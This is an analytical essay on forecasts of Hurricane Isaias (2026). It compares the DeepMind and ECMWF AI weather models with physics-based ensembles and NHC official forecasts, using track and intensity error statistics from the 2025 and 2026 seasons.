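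The average includes many weak storms and storms far out at sea, which are harder to forecast. Cangialosi and colleagues found that official track errors are usually smaller for stronger storms and when US watches and warnings are in effect, the latter probably because aircraft then collect more observations. Both conditions applied to Isaias on 8 October, so an error of 61 nautical miles is probably a little worse compared with similar forecasts than with the overall average.

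It's unclear whether NHC would have done better by following GDMI more closely, because where GDMI put the storm on 8 October isn't documented. The official forecast was still much better than the western ones. It missed the true landfall point by about 57 nautical miles, while a forecast of landfall at Biloxi would have missed by about 125 and one at the mouth of the Mississippi by about 165.

### The errors in landfall time

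More than three days before landfall, the DeepMind versions predicted its timing to within a few hours, while IFS ENS and GEFS predicted it at least 24 hours too late, according to HurriLab's comparison.

The average official error at three days is 90 nautical miles. If all of that error were along the track, a storm moving at 17 knots would arrive a little over five hours early or late. An error of a few hours is therefore good but not astonishing for a three-day forecast, while an error of a full day is far outside the normal range.

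If a forecast had exactly the right path for Isaias but ran a day late, then at the moment of landfall it would put the storm where the real one had been 24 hours earlier. NHC's forecast from 8 October gives a good estimate of that position, about 25.3° north, 89.1° west, which is about 340 nautical miles from Destin, or twice the distance from Destin to the mouth of the Mississippi. Measured in nautical miles, the physics-based ensembles were probably more wrong about when the storm would arrive than about where, although news coverage mostly described the disagreement as being about whether it would hit Louisiana or Florida.

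A forecast storm that made landfall in Louisiana was further behind Isaias than the difference between their landfall times. Isaias passed the latitude of the river mouth about five hours before it came ashore, so a forecast storm that reached the river mouth 24 hours after the real landfall was about 29 hours behind.

A hurricane that arrives a day earlier than forecast is more dangerous than one that arrives a day later, because people may still be packing or on the road when the wind and water reach them. When it comes late, they lose a day's work and may trust the next warning less, but they are out of danger.

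The DeepMind model's result for forecasts more than three days ahead comes from very few runs. On the usual six-hour timetable, only the runs of 1800 UTC on 6 October and 0000 UTC on 7 October started after the depression had formed and at least 72 hours before landfall. Two runs could be right by luck. The model's good scores at every lead time make that less likely, although they all come from the same storm.

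The model has not always had an advantage in timing. A month before Isaias, WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reported that Franklin credited NHC with more consistent timing in its forecasts for Hurricane Lowell, a Pacific storm.

### Same starting point, different forecasts

Some of these ensembles start from the same estimate of the atmosphere, which helps show where the errors came from. NOAA says that AIGEFS starts from GEFS. The DeepMind model starts from ECMWF's analysis, and AIFS ENS very probably does too, since ECMWF runs it alongside IFS ENS. The table groups HurriLab's results by starting analysis and method.

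| Starting analysis | Physics-based | AI |
|---|---|---|
| US weather service | GEFS: worst group | AIGEFS: middle group |
| ECMWF | IFS ENS: worst group | AIFS ENS: middle group; DeepMind model: best |

The results varied with the method rather than the starting analysis, so the gap must have come mostly from how each program calculated the later weather. The US pair is the stronger evidence because NOAA documents that both programs started from the same analysis.

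The starting analyses may still have been poor. If both showed the young Isaias as too weak and shallow, an AI model could have learned from past storms to correct for that flaw, while a physics-based model would have moved the shallow storm with the winds at lower altitudes. This is especially plausible for AIGEFS, because the US agency trained it on the agency's own analyses. A weak starting storm could then be the original cause of the error, even though only the physics-based ensembles made it.

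Researchers could test this by swapping the models' starting analyses. They could start the DeepMind cyclone model from the US analysis of 6 October, to see whether its track moves west, and start the GFS from ECMWF's analysis. If neither track changed much, the starting analyses would matter little. If the DeepMind track moved far, its success with Isaias would owe more to ECMWF's data assimilation than HurriLab's ranking suggests.

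The gap between the DeepMind model and AIFS ENS is harder to explain, because both are neural networks and both probably started from ECMWF's analysis. The storm archive in the DeepMind model's training data is unlikely to be the main reason, because it hardly improved track forecasts for the first five days. AIFS ENS may also have had a wider spread, and the fair energy score doesn't show how much of the gap came from that. With only one storm, the DeepMind model's lead over AIFS ENS could easily be chance. The gap between the AI and physics-based ensembles is more convincing, because it was wide and appeared with both centres' analyses.

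The US weather service also runs a hybrid ensemble, HGEFS, which combines the members of AIGEFS and GEFS. NOAA reports that it consistently beats both of those ensembles, but it probably would not have beaten both for Isaias. If all 31 AI members had put landfall 40 miles too far west and all 31 physics-based members had put it 150 miles too far west, the two ensembles would score 40 and 150. The hybrid's score would be its members' average distance from the truth, 95 miles, minus half their average distance from each other, 28 miles. That gives 67, which is much better than GEFS alone and clearly worse than AIGEFS alone. A forecaster who did not yet know which ensemble was more accurate would still have had good reason to prefer the hybrid.

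## What the 2025 and 2026 seasons add to one storm

Isaias alone is weak evidence about which kind of model is better, even though HurriLab's scores for the storm had a clear winner. The models produce a new forecast every six hours, but the errors in those forecasts are related because each run builds on an earlier one and the same ridge and trough steer the storm throughout.

Statisticians allow for this by working out how many independent forecasts a related set is worth. If there are n forecasts and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, the set is worth:

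n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The National Hurricane Center (NHC) can check eleven one-day forecasts for Isaias. If r is 0.5, which is only an assumed value, they count as 11 / (1 + 10 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8 independent forecasts. With the same r, a thousand forecasts would count as about two.

A single win should therefore change a forecaster's opinion only a little. Suppose a forecaster thinks two cases are equally likely: an AI model is no better than its rival and wins on 50% of storms, or it is clearly better and wins on 70%. After one win, the odds that it is better are 0.7 to 0.5, a probability of 58%. After eight wins in ten storms, the probability is 84%. The wide margin on Isaias is stronger evidence than the win alone, but it comes from one weather pattern.

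News coverage is another problem, because a contest between models makes a better story when one side wins clearly. Bloomberg's *AI Lost Out to Traditional Models in Forecasting NYC's Blizzard* (2026) reported that the GFS had consistently predicted a major snowstorm for New York that February, while AI models were less certain. Many forecasters hesitated because the GFS stood alone and had a poor recent record. A reader who knew about only one of the two storms would trust the GFS after the blizzard or Google's model after Isaias.

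Freedman reports in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*, a CNN article, that Wallace Hogsett, then at NHC, and a Google DeepMind representative both warned against judging the model by one storm. They were referring to Hurricane Melissa, which the model had forecast very well.

### The Atlantic in 2025

NHC's verification report for 2025 gives the fairest comparison, because Cangialosi and colleagues scored every model on the same forecasts and used only the early versions. The table shows average track errors in nautical miles.

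| Lead time | Forecasts | Official forecast | DeepMind (GDMI) | HCCA | ECMWF model | GFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 193 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 20.5 | 22.4 | 26.8 |
| 24 hours | 170 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 31.3 | 37.8 | 46.0 |
| 48 hours | 135 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 52.5 | 65.2 | 78.9 |
| 72 hours | 103 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 87.4 | 102.7 | 128.6 |
| 96 hours | 78 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 118.4 | 126.2 | 221.3 |
| 120 hours | 59 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 162.4 | 174.5 | 362.3 |

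The report describes GDMI as slightly better than the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours. "Slightly" seems too modest for most of that range, since GDMI's errors were 15 to 18% smaller from 24 to 72 hours. The wording makes more sense in terms of skill, which NHC defines as the percentage by which a forecast reduces the error of CLIPER5, its simple baseline formula. CLIPER5 was off by 293.5 nautical miles at three days, so the skill of the two forecasts was:

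Official forecast: 100 × (293.5 − 81.4) / 293.5 ≈ 72%

GDMI: 100 × (293.5 − 66.5) / 293.5 ≈ 77%

Both were far better than the formula and differed from each other by five percentage points. The 15 nautical miles that separated them at three days is less than half the distance from Destin to Pensacola on the Gulf coast. The distance between the Mississippi and Florida landfalls forecast for Isaias was much larger than the model's usual advantage.

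At five days, the DeepMind model's average error was 173 nautical miles, about the same as the 175 of the best physics-based model, the ECMWF's. HCCA did better than both. News reports on the 2025 season mostly compared the DeepMind model with the GFS instead. TechSpot (2025) reported preliminary figures from Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, who put the five-day error over 13 storms at 165 nautical miles for DeepMind and 360 for the GFS. NHC's final figures are close to his. The GFS's very bad year contributed as much to this gap as the DeepMind model's good one.

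The comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic storms because the DeepMind forecasts were not available early in the season. This probably matters little, since the comparison still includes 193 of the 215 twelve-hour forecasts that NHC could check that year, and 59 of the 64 five-day forecasts.

GDMI also influences the official forecast. NHC forecasters first used AI models in their live work in 2025, so the official track sometimes benefited from GDMI. At other times, GDMI's forecasts arrived too late for them to use (Hagen, 2025, *Tropical Cyclone Report Hurricane Humberto*). The official forecast would probably have trailed GDMI by more if forecasters hadn't had the model, and by less if every run had arrived on time.

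Local 10 published a chart of the 2025 Atlantic and Pacific storms in which ECMWF's AI model, like DeepMind's, had smaller track errors than the official forecast. The Isaias forecasts therefore fit a pattern in which AI models from more than one developer predict storm tracks well.

### The eastern Pacific in 2025

The eastern Pacific is a useful second test because its storms are different. NHC's track forecasts there were the most accurate on record at every lead time from one to five days, so they are a strong benchmark for the DeepMind model. The table shows how much smaller GDMI's average error was than the official forecast's, calculated from the figures in NHC's report.

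| Lead time | Atlantic | Eastern Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 15% smaller | 1% larger |
| 48 hours | 16% smaller | 6% smaller |
| 72 hours | 18% smaller | 14% smaller |
| 96 hours | 2% smaller | 27% smaller |
| 120 hours | 3% larger | 22% smaller |

The model's advantage was greatest at lead times of up to three days in the Atlantic, and of four and five days in the eastern Pacific. There is no obvious reason why one network should be good at short forecasts in one ocean and long forecasts in the other, so part of this contrast probably comes from which storms happened to form. The model was clearly ahead in both basins only at two and three days, which are also the lead times at which forecasters had to choose between Louisiana and Florida for Isaias.

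The Pacific comparison has larger gaps. It leaves out the first five storms and includes only 180 of the 262 twelve-hour forecasts and 49 of the 67 five-day forecasts.

Hogsett told the National Weather Service that, over many storms, the official forecast is more skillful and consistent than any single model. NHC's figures for 2023 to 2025 support this for the physics-based models in the Atlantic, but not for the DeepMind model (GDMI), which had smaller track errors than the official forecast at most lead times in both basins in 2025.

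### The 2026 season

James Franklin compiled figures for 2026 up to 6 September, a month before Isaias, combining storms in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. WPLG Local 10 reports that the DeepMind model had the smallest track errors of the publicly available models he compared. Its five-day errors were as much as 30% smaller than the official forecast's, and its four- and five-day errors were also well below HCCA's.

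This is a larger lead than in 2025. Across the two basins in that year's report combined, with every forecast weighted equally, GDMI's error was 17% smaller than the official forecast's at three days, 11% smaller at four and 6% smaller at five.

As Franklin pointed out, the September comparison included neither ECMWF's physics-based model nor its AI model. In the Atlantic in 2025, the physics-based model had almost matched DeepMind at five days, and the AI model had also beaten the official track forecast that year. The figures therefore show that DeepMind was ahead of NHC and the American models in 2026, but they don't show how it compared with the ECMWF models.

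Most of the long forecasts in Franklin's figures probably came from the Pacific, because the Atlantic had not produced a hurricane by 6 September and a five-day forecast can be checked only if the storm lasts that long. The DeepMind model had also done best at long range in the Pacific in 2025, so the 30% lead may partly reflect where the storms were. NHC relied on the model's 2026 record, which came largely from the Pacific, to forecast Isaias in the Atlantic.

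Franklin updated his figures in October. A week after Isaias came ashore, Lowry reported that the DeepMind model was still ahead of the official track forecast in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. The September figures are the better test of whether Isaias was a fluke, because they predate it. Isaias will have little effect on the long-range averages anyway, because it reached land so soon after it formed.

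Two good seasons in a row are stronger evidence of a model's skill than one. The best model for five-day tracks in the Atlantic has often changed from season to season since 2001, partly because developers keep changing their models, according to Cangialosi in *What the Models Do and What they Don't Do*. The DeepMind model's results in 2025 and 2026 also agree with Google's earlier tests on the storms of 2023 and 2024. Unlike those tests, the 2025 and 2026 results come from forecasts that Google issued before anyone knew what the storms would do.

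### Two storms that physics-based models predicted better

The model's good seasonal averages include some poor results on individual storms. After each storm, an NHC forecaster writes a report that compares the track errors of the main models. Two Atlantic hurricanes of September 2025, Gabrielle and Humberto, show how quickly the ranking can change. The Gabrielle figures come from Blake (2025), *Tropical Cyclone Report Hurricane Gabrielle*, and all errors are in nautical miles.

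| Storm and lead time | Forecasts | Official forecast | DeepMind (GDMI) | ECMWF model | GFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabrielle, 24 hours | 27 | 26.2 | 25.6 | 29.6 | 30.8 |
| Gabrielle, 48 hours | 23 | 40.0 | 46.3 | 42.5 | 51.1 |
| Gabrielle, 72 hours | 18 | 74.5 | 91.9 | 77.5 | 89.7 |
| Gabrielle, 96 hours | 14 | 142.6 | 177.4 | 146.8 | 209.3 |
| Gabrielle, 120 hours | 10 | 298.6 | 327.0 | 326.7 | 411.1 |
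| Humberto, 24 hours | 18 | 25.9 | 20.7 | 35.9 | 23.0 |
| Humberto, 48 hours | 15 | 42.9 | 30.8 | 77.1 | 31.7 |
| Humberto, 72 hours | 11 | 75.9 | 54.4 | 141.6 | 43.6 |
| Humberto, 96 hours | 7 | 100.4 | 77.6 | 207.6 | 75.1 |
| Humberto, 120 hours | 3 | 120.0 | 103.6 | 231.7 | 67.8 |

Gabrielle formed on 17 September, turned north near Bermuda and then crossed the Atlantic towards the Azores. The DeepMind model was the most accurate for the first day, but the ECMWF model was better from one and a half to four days, and at three days even the GFS was slightly more accurate than DeepMind. The Canadian weather service's model, which had been poor up to three days, was off by only 131 nautical miles at five days, compared with 327 for DeepMind.

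Forecast errors grow quickly when a storm speeds up, as Gabrielle did. On the morning of 25 September, it was moving at about 30 knots, so a forecast with exactly the right path would have been 180 nautical miles off if it ran six hours late. Some of the model's long-range error may have been in timing rather than path, but Blake does not separate the two.

Humberto formed as Gabrielle was nearing the Azores. This time the ECMWF model did poorly, with a three-day error more than twice DeepMind's. DeepMind was the best model up to 48 hours, and the GFS was generally the best from 60 hours onwards. DeepMind also beat the official forecast at every lead time. The five-day comparison is based on only three forecasts.

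Someone choosing a model based on Gabrielle would have chosen the ECMWF model. A week later, its three-day forecasts were off by an average of 142 nautical miles, compared with 44 for the GFS, which had looked unreliable at long range during Gabrielle.

One storm can even decide the result of a whole season at long lead times. If the ten five-day forecasts for Gabrielle are among the 59 in NHC's seasonal comparison, as they should be, the average errors for the other 49 are:

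Official forecast: (59 × 168.5 − 10 × 298.6) / 49 ≈ 142 nautical miles

GDMI: (59 × 173.1 − 10 × 327.0) / 49 ≈ 142 nautical miles

Without DeepMind's worst storm, the official forecast's small lead at five days disappears, and DeepMind's advantage at four days grows from 2% to about 10%. A model's score should include its worst storm, but the size of the change shows how unreliable the ranking at four and five days is after a single season. The results at two and three days are more reliable because they come from more forecasts and agree across both basins.

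### Storms that resembled Isaias

The seasonal averages include many storms with predictable tracks, so they do not directly measure how well the model does when other models disagree. A few 2025 storms are closer to Isaias in that respect.

In October 2025, Melissa moved through weak steering winds, and forecasters were unsure how quickly it would develop. Both were also true of Isaias at first. A NOAA presentation on Melissa describes a large spread among the models. Even so, NHC's track forecast for western Jamaica, made four days before landfall, was off by only 11 nautical miles. The DeepMind model's track forecasts were about as good as the official ones or slightly better, and considerably better than those of any other single model.

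Before Imelda formed in September 2025, models disagreed about whether it would move up against the US East Coast or turn out to sea, which it did. The DeepMind model did very well overall, according to The Eyewall's *2025 Atlantic Hurricane Season in review*, but so did the UK Met Office's physics-based model, which was among those that had kept the storm farther east. Unlike the disagreement over Isaias, this one did not divide AI models from physics-based ones.

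In Franklin's comparison of forecasts for Hurricane Erin in August 2025, the Google DeepMind model had the best track and strength forecasts for the first three days and was competitive with the best ones up to five days (Local 10, *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin*, 2025). At the end of the season, Franklin told Freedman that the model had been the most accurate overall, though not equally good on every storm.

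These cases make it more likely that the model's success with Isaias came from skill. But meteorologists chose the cases because they were interesting, so they can't be used to calculate a reliable success rate for storms on which the models disagree. A better test would be to list every forecast since June 2025 in which the DeepMind and ECMWF tracks were more than, say, 100 nautical miles apart three days ahead, and count how often each was closer to the storm's actual position.

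### Hurricane Lowell and the value of a steady forecast

In early September 2026, Hurricane Lowell passed close to Kauaʻi and Niʻihau, the westernmost of Hawaii's main islands. In the three days before its closest approach, its track shifted a long way east, and those islands faced a possible direct hit. The DeepMind model had substantially smaller track errors for Lowell than any other model or the official forecast. But at first its forecasts jumped back and forth between runs, while NHC's moved gradually east. Franklin thought NHC had settled on the correct track sooner.

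Both results can be true, because the average error covers all of a storm's forecasts, while the jumps are changes between successive forecasts for the same moment. In the invented example below, two models each make five forecasts of where a storm will cross the coast. The numbers are the distances in miles between each forecast and where the storm actually crosses.

| Forecast | Model A | Model B |
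|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 west | 60 west |
| 2 | 20 east | 50 west |
| 3 | 50 west | 40 west |
| 4 | 10 east | 30 west |
| 5 | 0 | 20 west |
| Average error | 28 | 40 |
| Average change between forecasts | 55 | 10 |

Model A is more accurate, but an emergency manager who followed it would have moved the threatened area by 80 miles, then 70 back, then 60 forward again. An evacuation takes many hours, and officials cannot reverse it with every new model run. People told twice that the storm is going elsewhere may also ignore the third warning.

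NHC therefore waits to see whether a shift persists before following it fully. Suppose the best model moves its landfall point 80 miles east, and the forecaster closes half of the remaining gap every six hours. If the shift persists, the official forecast is 40 miles behind the model at first, 20 miles behind after six hours and 10 miles behind after twelve. If the next run returns to the old position, the official forecast moves 40 miles east and then 20 miles back, while the model moves 80 miles each way.

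When a model is right to move its track, NHC's policy of shifting the official track gradually leaves the official forecast with a larger error. NHC accepts some loss of accuracy, according to WPLG Local 10, so part of DeepMind's lead over the official forecast comes from this policy. The policy probably also made the official forecast for Isaias less accurate, when NHC moved its track only part of the way towards GDMI and HCCA.

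A steadier forecast can also be more accurate. For the Atlantic storms of 2023 to 2025, Cangialosi and colleagues compared how much each forecast changed between cycles at around four and five days. The official forecast was steadier and more accurate than the GFS, the ECMWF model, the UK model and HCCA. It was about as accurate as a simple average of several models but changed less.

That comparison did not include the DeepMind model, so it is hard to say whether Lowell was typical. Lowell is also a single storm, so it calls for the same caution as Isaias and is not enough to conclude that the model's forecasts are usually jumpy. According to Lowry's account of HurriLab's results, the model's forecasts for Isaias were consistent throughout.

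### Forecasts of strength

The DeepMind model's advantage is much smaller for a storm's strength than for its path. According to Meszaros's paraphrase, Michael Brennan said that NHC's "blended forecast" beat the model on the strength of Isaias. The paraphrase is the only source for this remark and gives no figures. "Blended forecast" most likely means the official forecast, because Brennan describes that elsewhere in the NPR report as a blend of the best models, but it could mean an aid such as HCCA.

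The remark is consistent with the seasonal record. The table gives the 2025 average errors in maximum wind speed, in knots, from NHC's verification report. The HAFS column is for one of the two versions of that regional model.

| Basin and lead time | Official forecast | DeepMind (GDMI) | HCCA | HAFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 24 hours | 9.3 | 9.4 | 9.2 | 10.7 |
| Atlantic, 48 hours | 13.1 | 12.3 | 14.9 | 15.5 |
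| Atlantic, 72 hours | 14.6 | 14.6 | 17.7 | 16.2 |
| Atlantic, 120 hours | 20.4 | 21.9 | 21.3 | 21.8 |
| Eastern Pacific, 24 hours | 7.9 | 8.6 | 7.2 | 10.6 |
| Eastern Pacific, 48 hours | 10.3 | 11.5 | 10.6 | 12.6 |
| Eastern Pacific, 72 hours | 10.5 | 12.9 | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Eastern Pacific, 120 hours | 14.2 | 16.7 | 14.1 | 12.0 |

In the Atlantic, the official forecast and the DeepMind model were almost equally accurate. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast was more accurate at every lead time, and at five days HAFS, a physics-based model, was more accurate than both. In 2026, up to 6 September, DeepMind was again about as accurate as the official forecast, and HCCA was the most accurate. It is therefore normal for the official forecast to predict a single storm's strength better than the DeepMind model.

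The two forecasts for Isaias may not have been far apart, since on 8 October NHC's predicted winds were close to those of both HCCA and GDMI. Isaias was also a hard test because its winds rose by about 35 knots in six hours. NHC defines rapid intensification as a rise of at least 30 knots in 24 hours.

A model can help forecasters predict a storm's strength even if their own forecast turns out better. About three days before Melissa reached Jamaica, the DeepMind model gave NHC unusual confidence that the storm would strengthen rapidly, Freedman reports. NHC went on to predict a Category 5 hurricane while Melissa was still in Category 1, which it had never done before. According to The Eyewall, NHC's official forecasts of Melissa's strength were still better than those of virtually every model, including DeepMind's, except at five days. The forecasters could improve on the DeepMind model's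 output with aircraft reports, satellite images and other models.

ECMWF's AI model has a much larger problem with storm strength. In August 2026, the centre introduced a correction that reduced the model's strength errors by a factor of three in its developers' tests on the storms of 2025. But the correction applies only to the single run, not yet to the AI ensemble. During Isaias, forecasters could therefore take the ensemble's path forecasts seriously while expecting its wind forecasts to be too weak.
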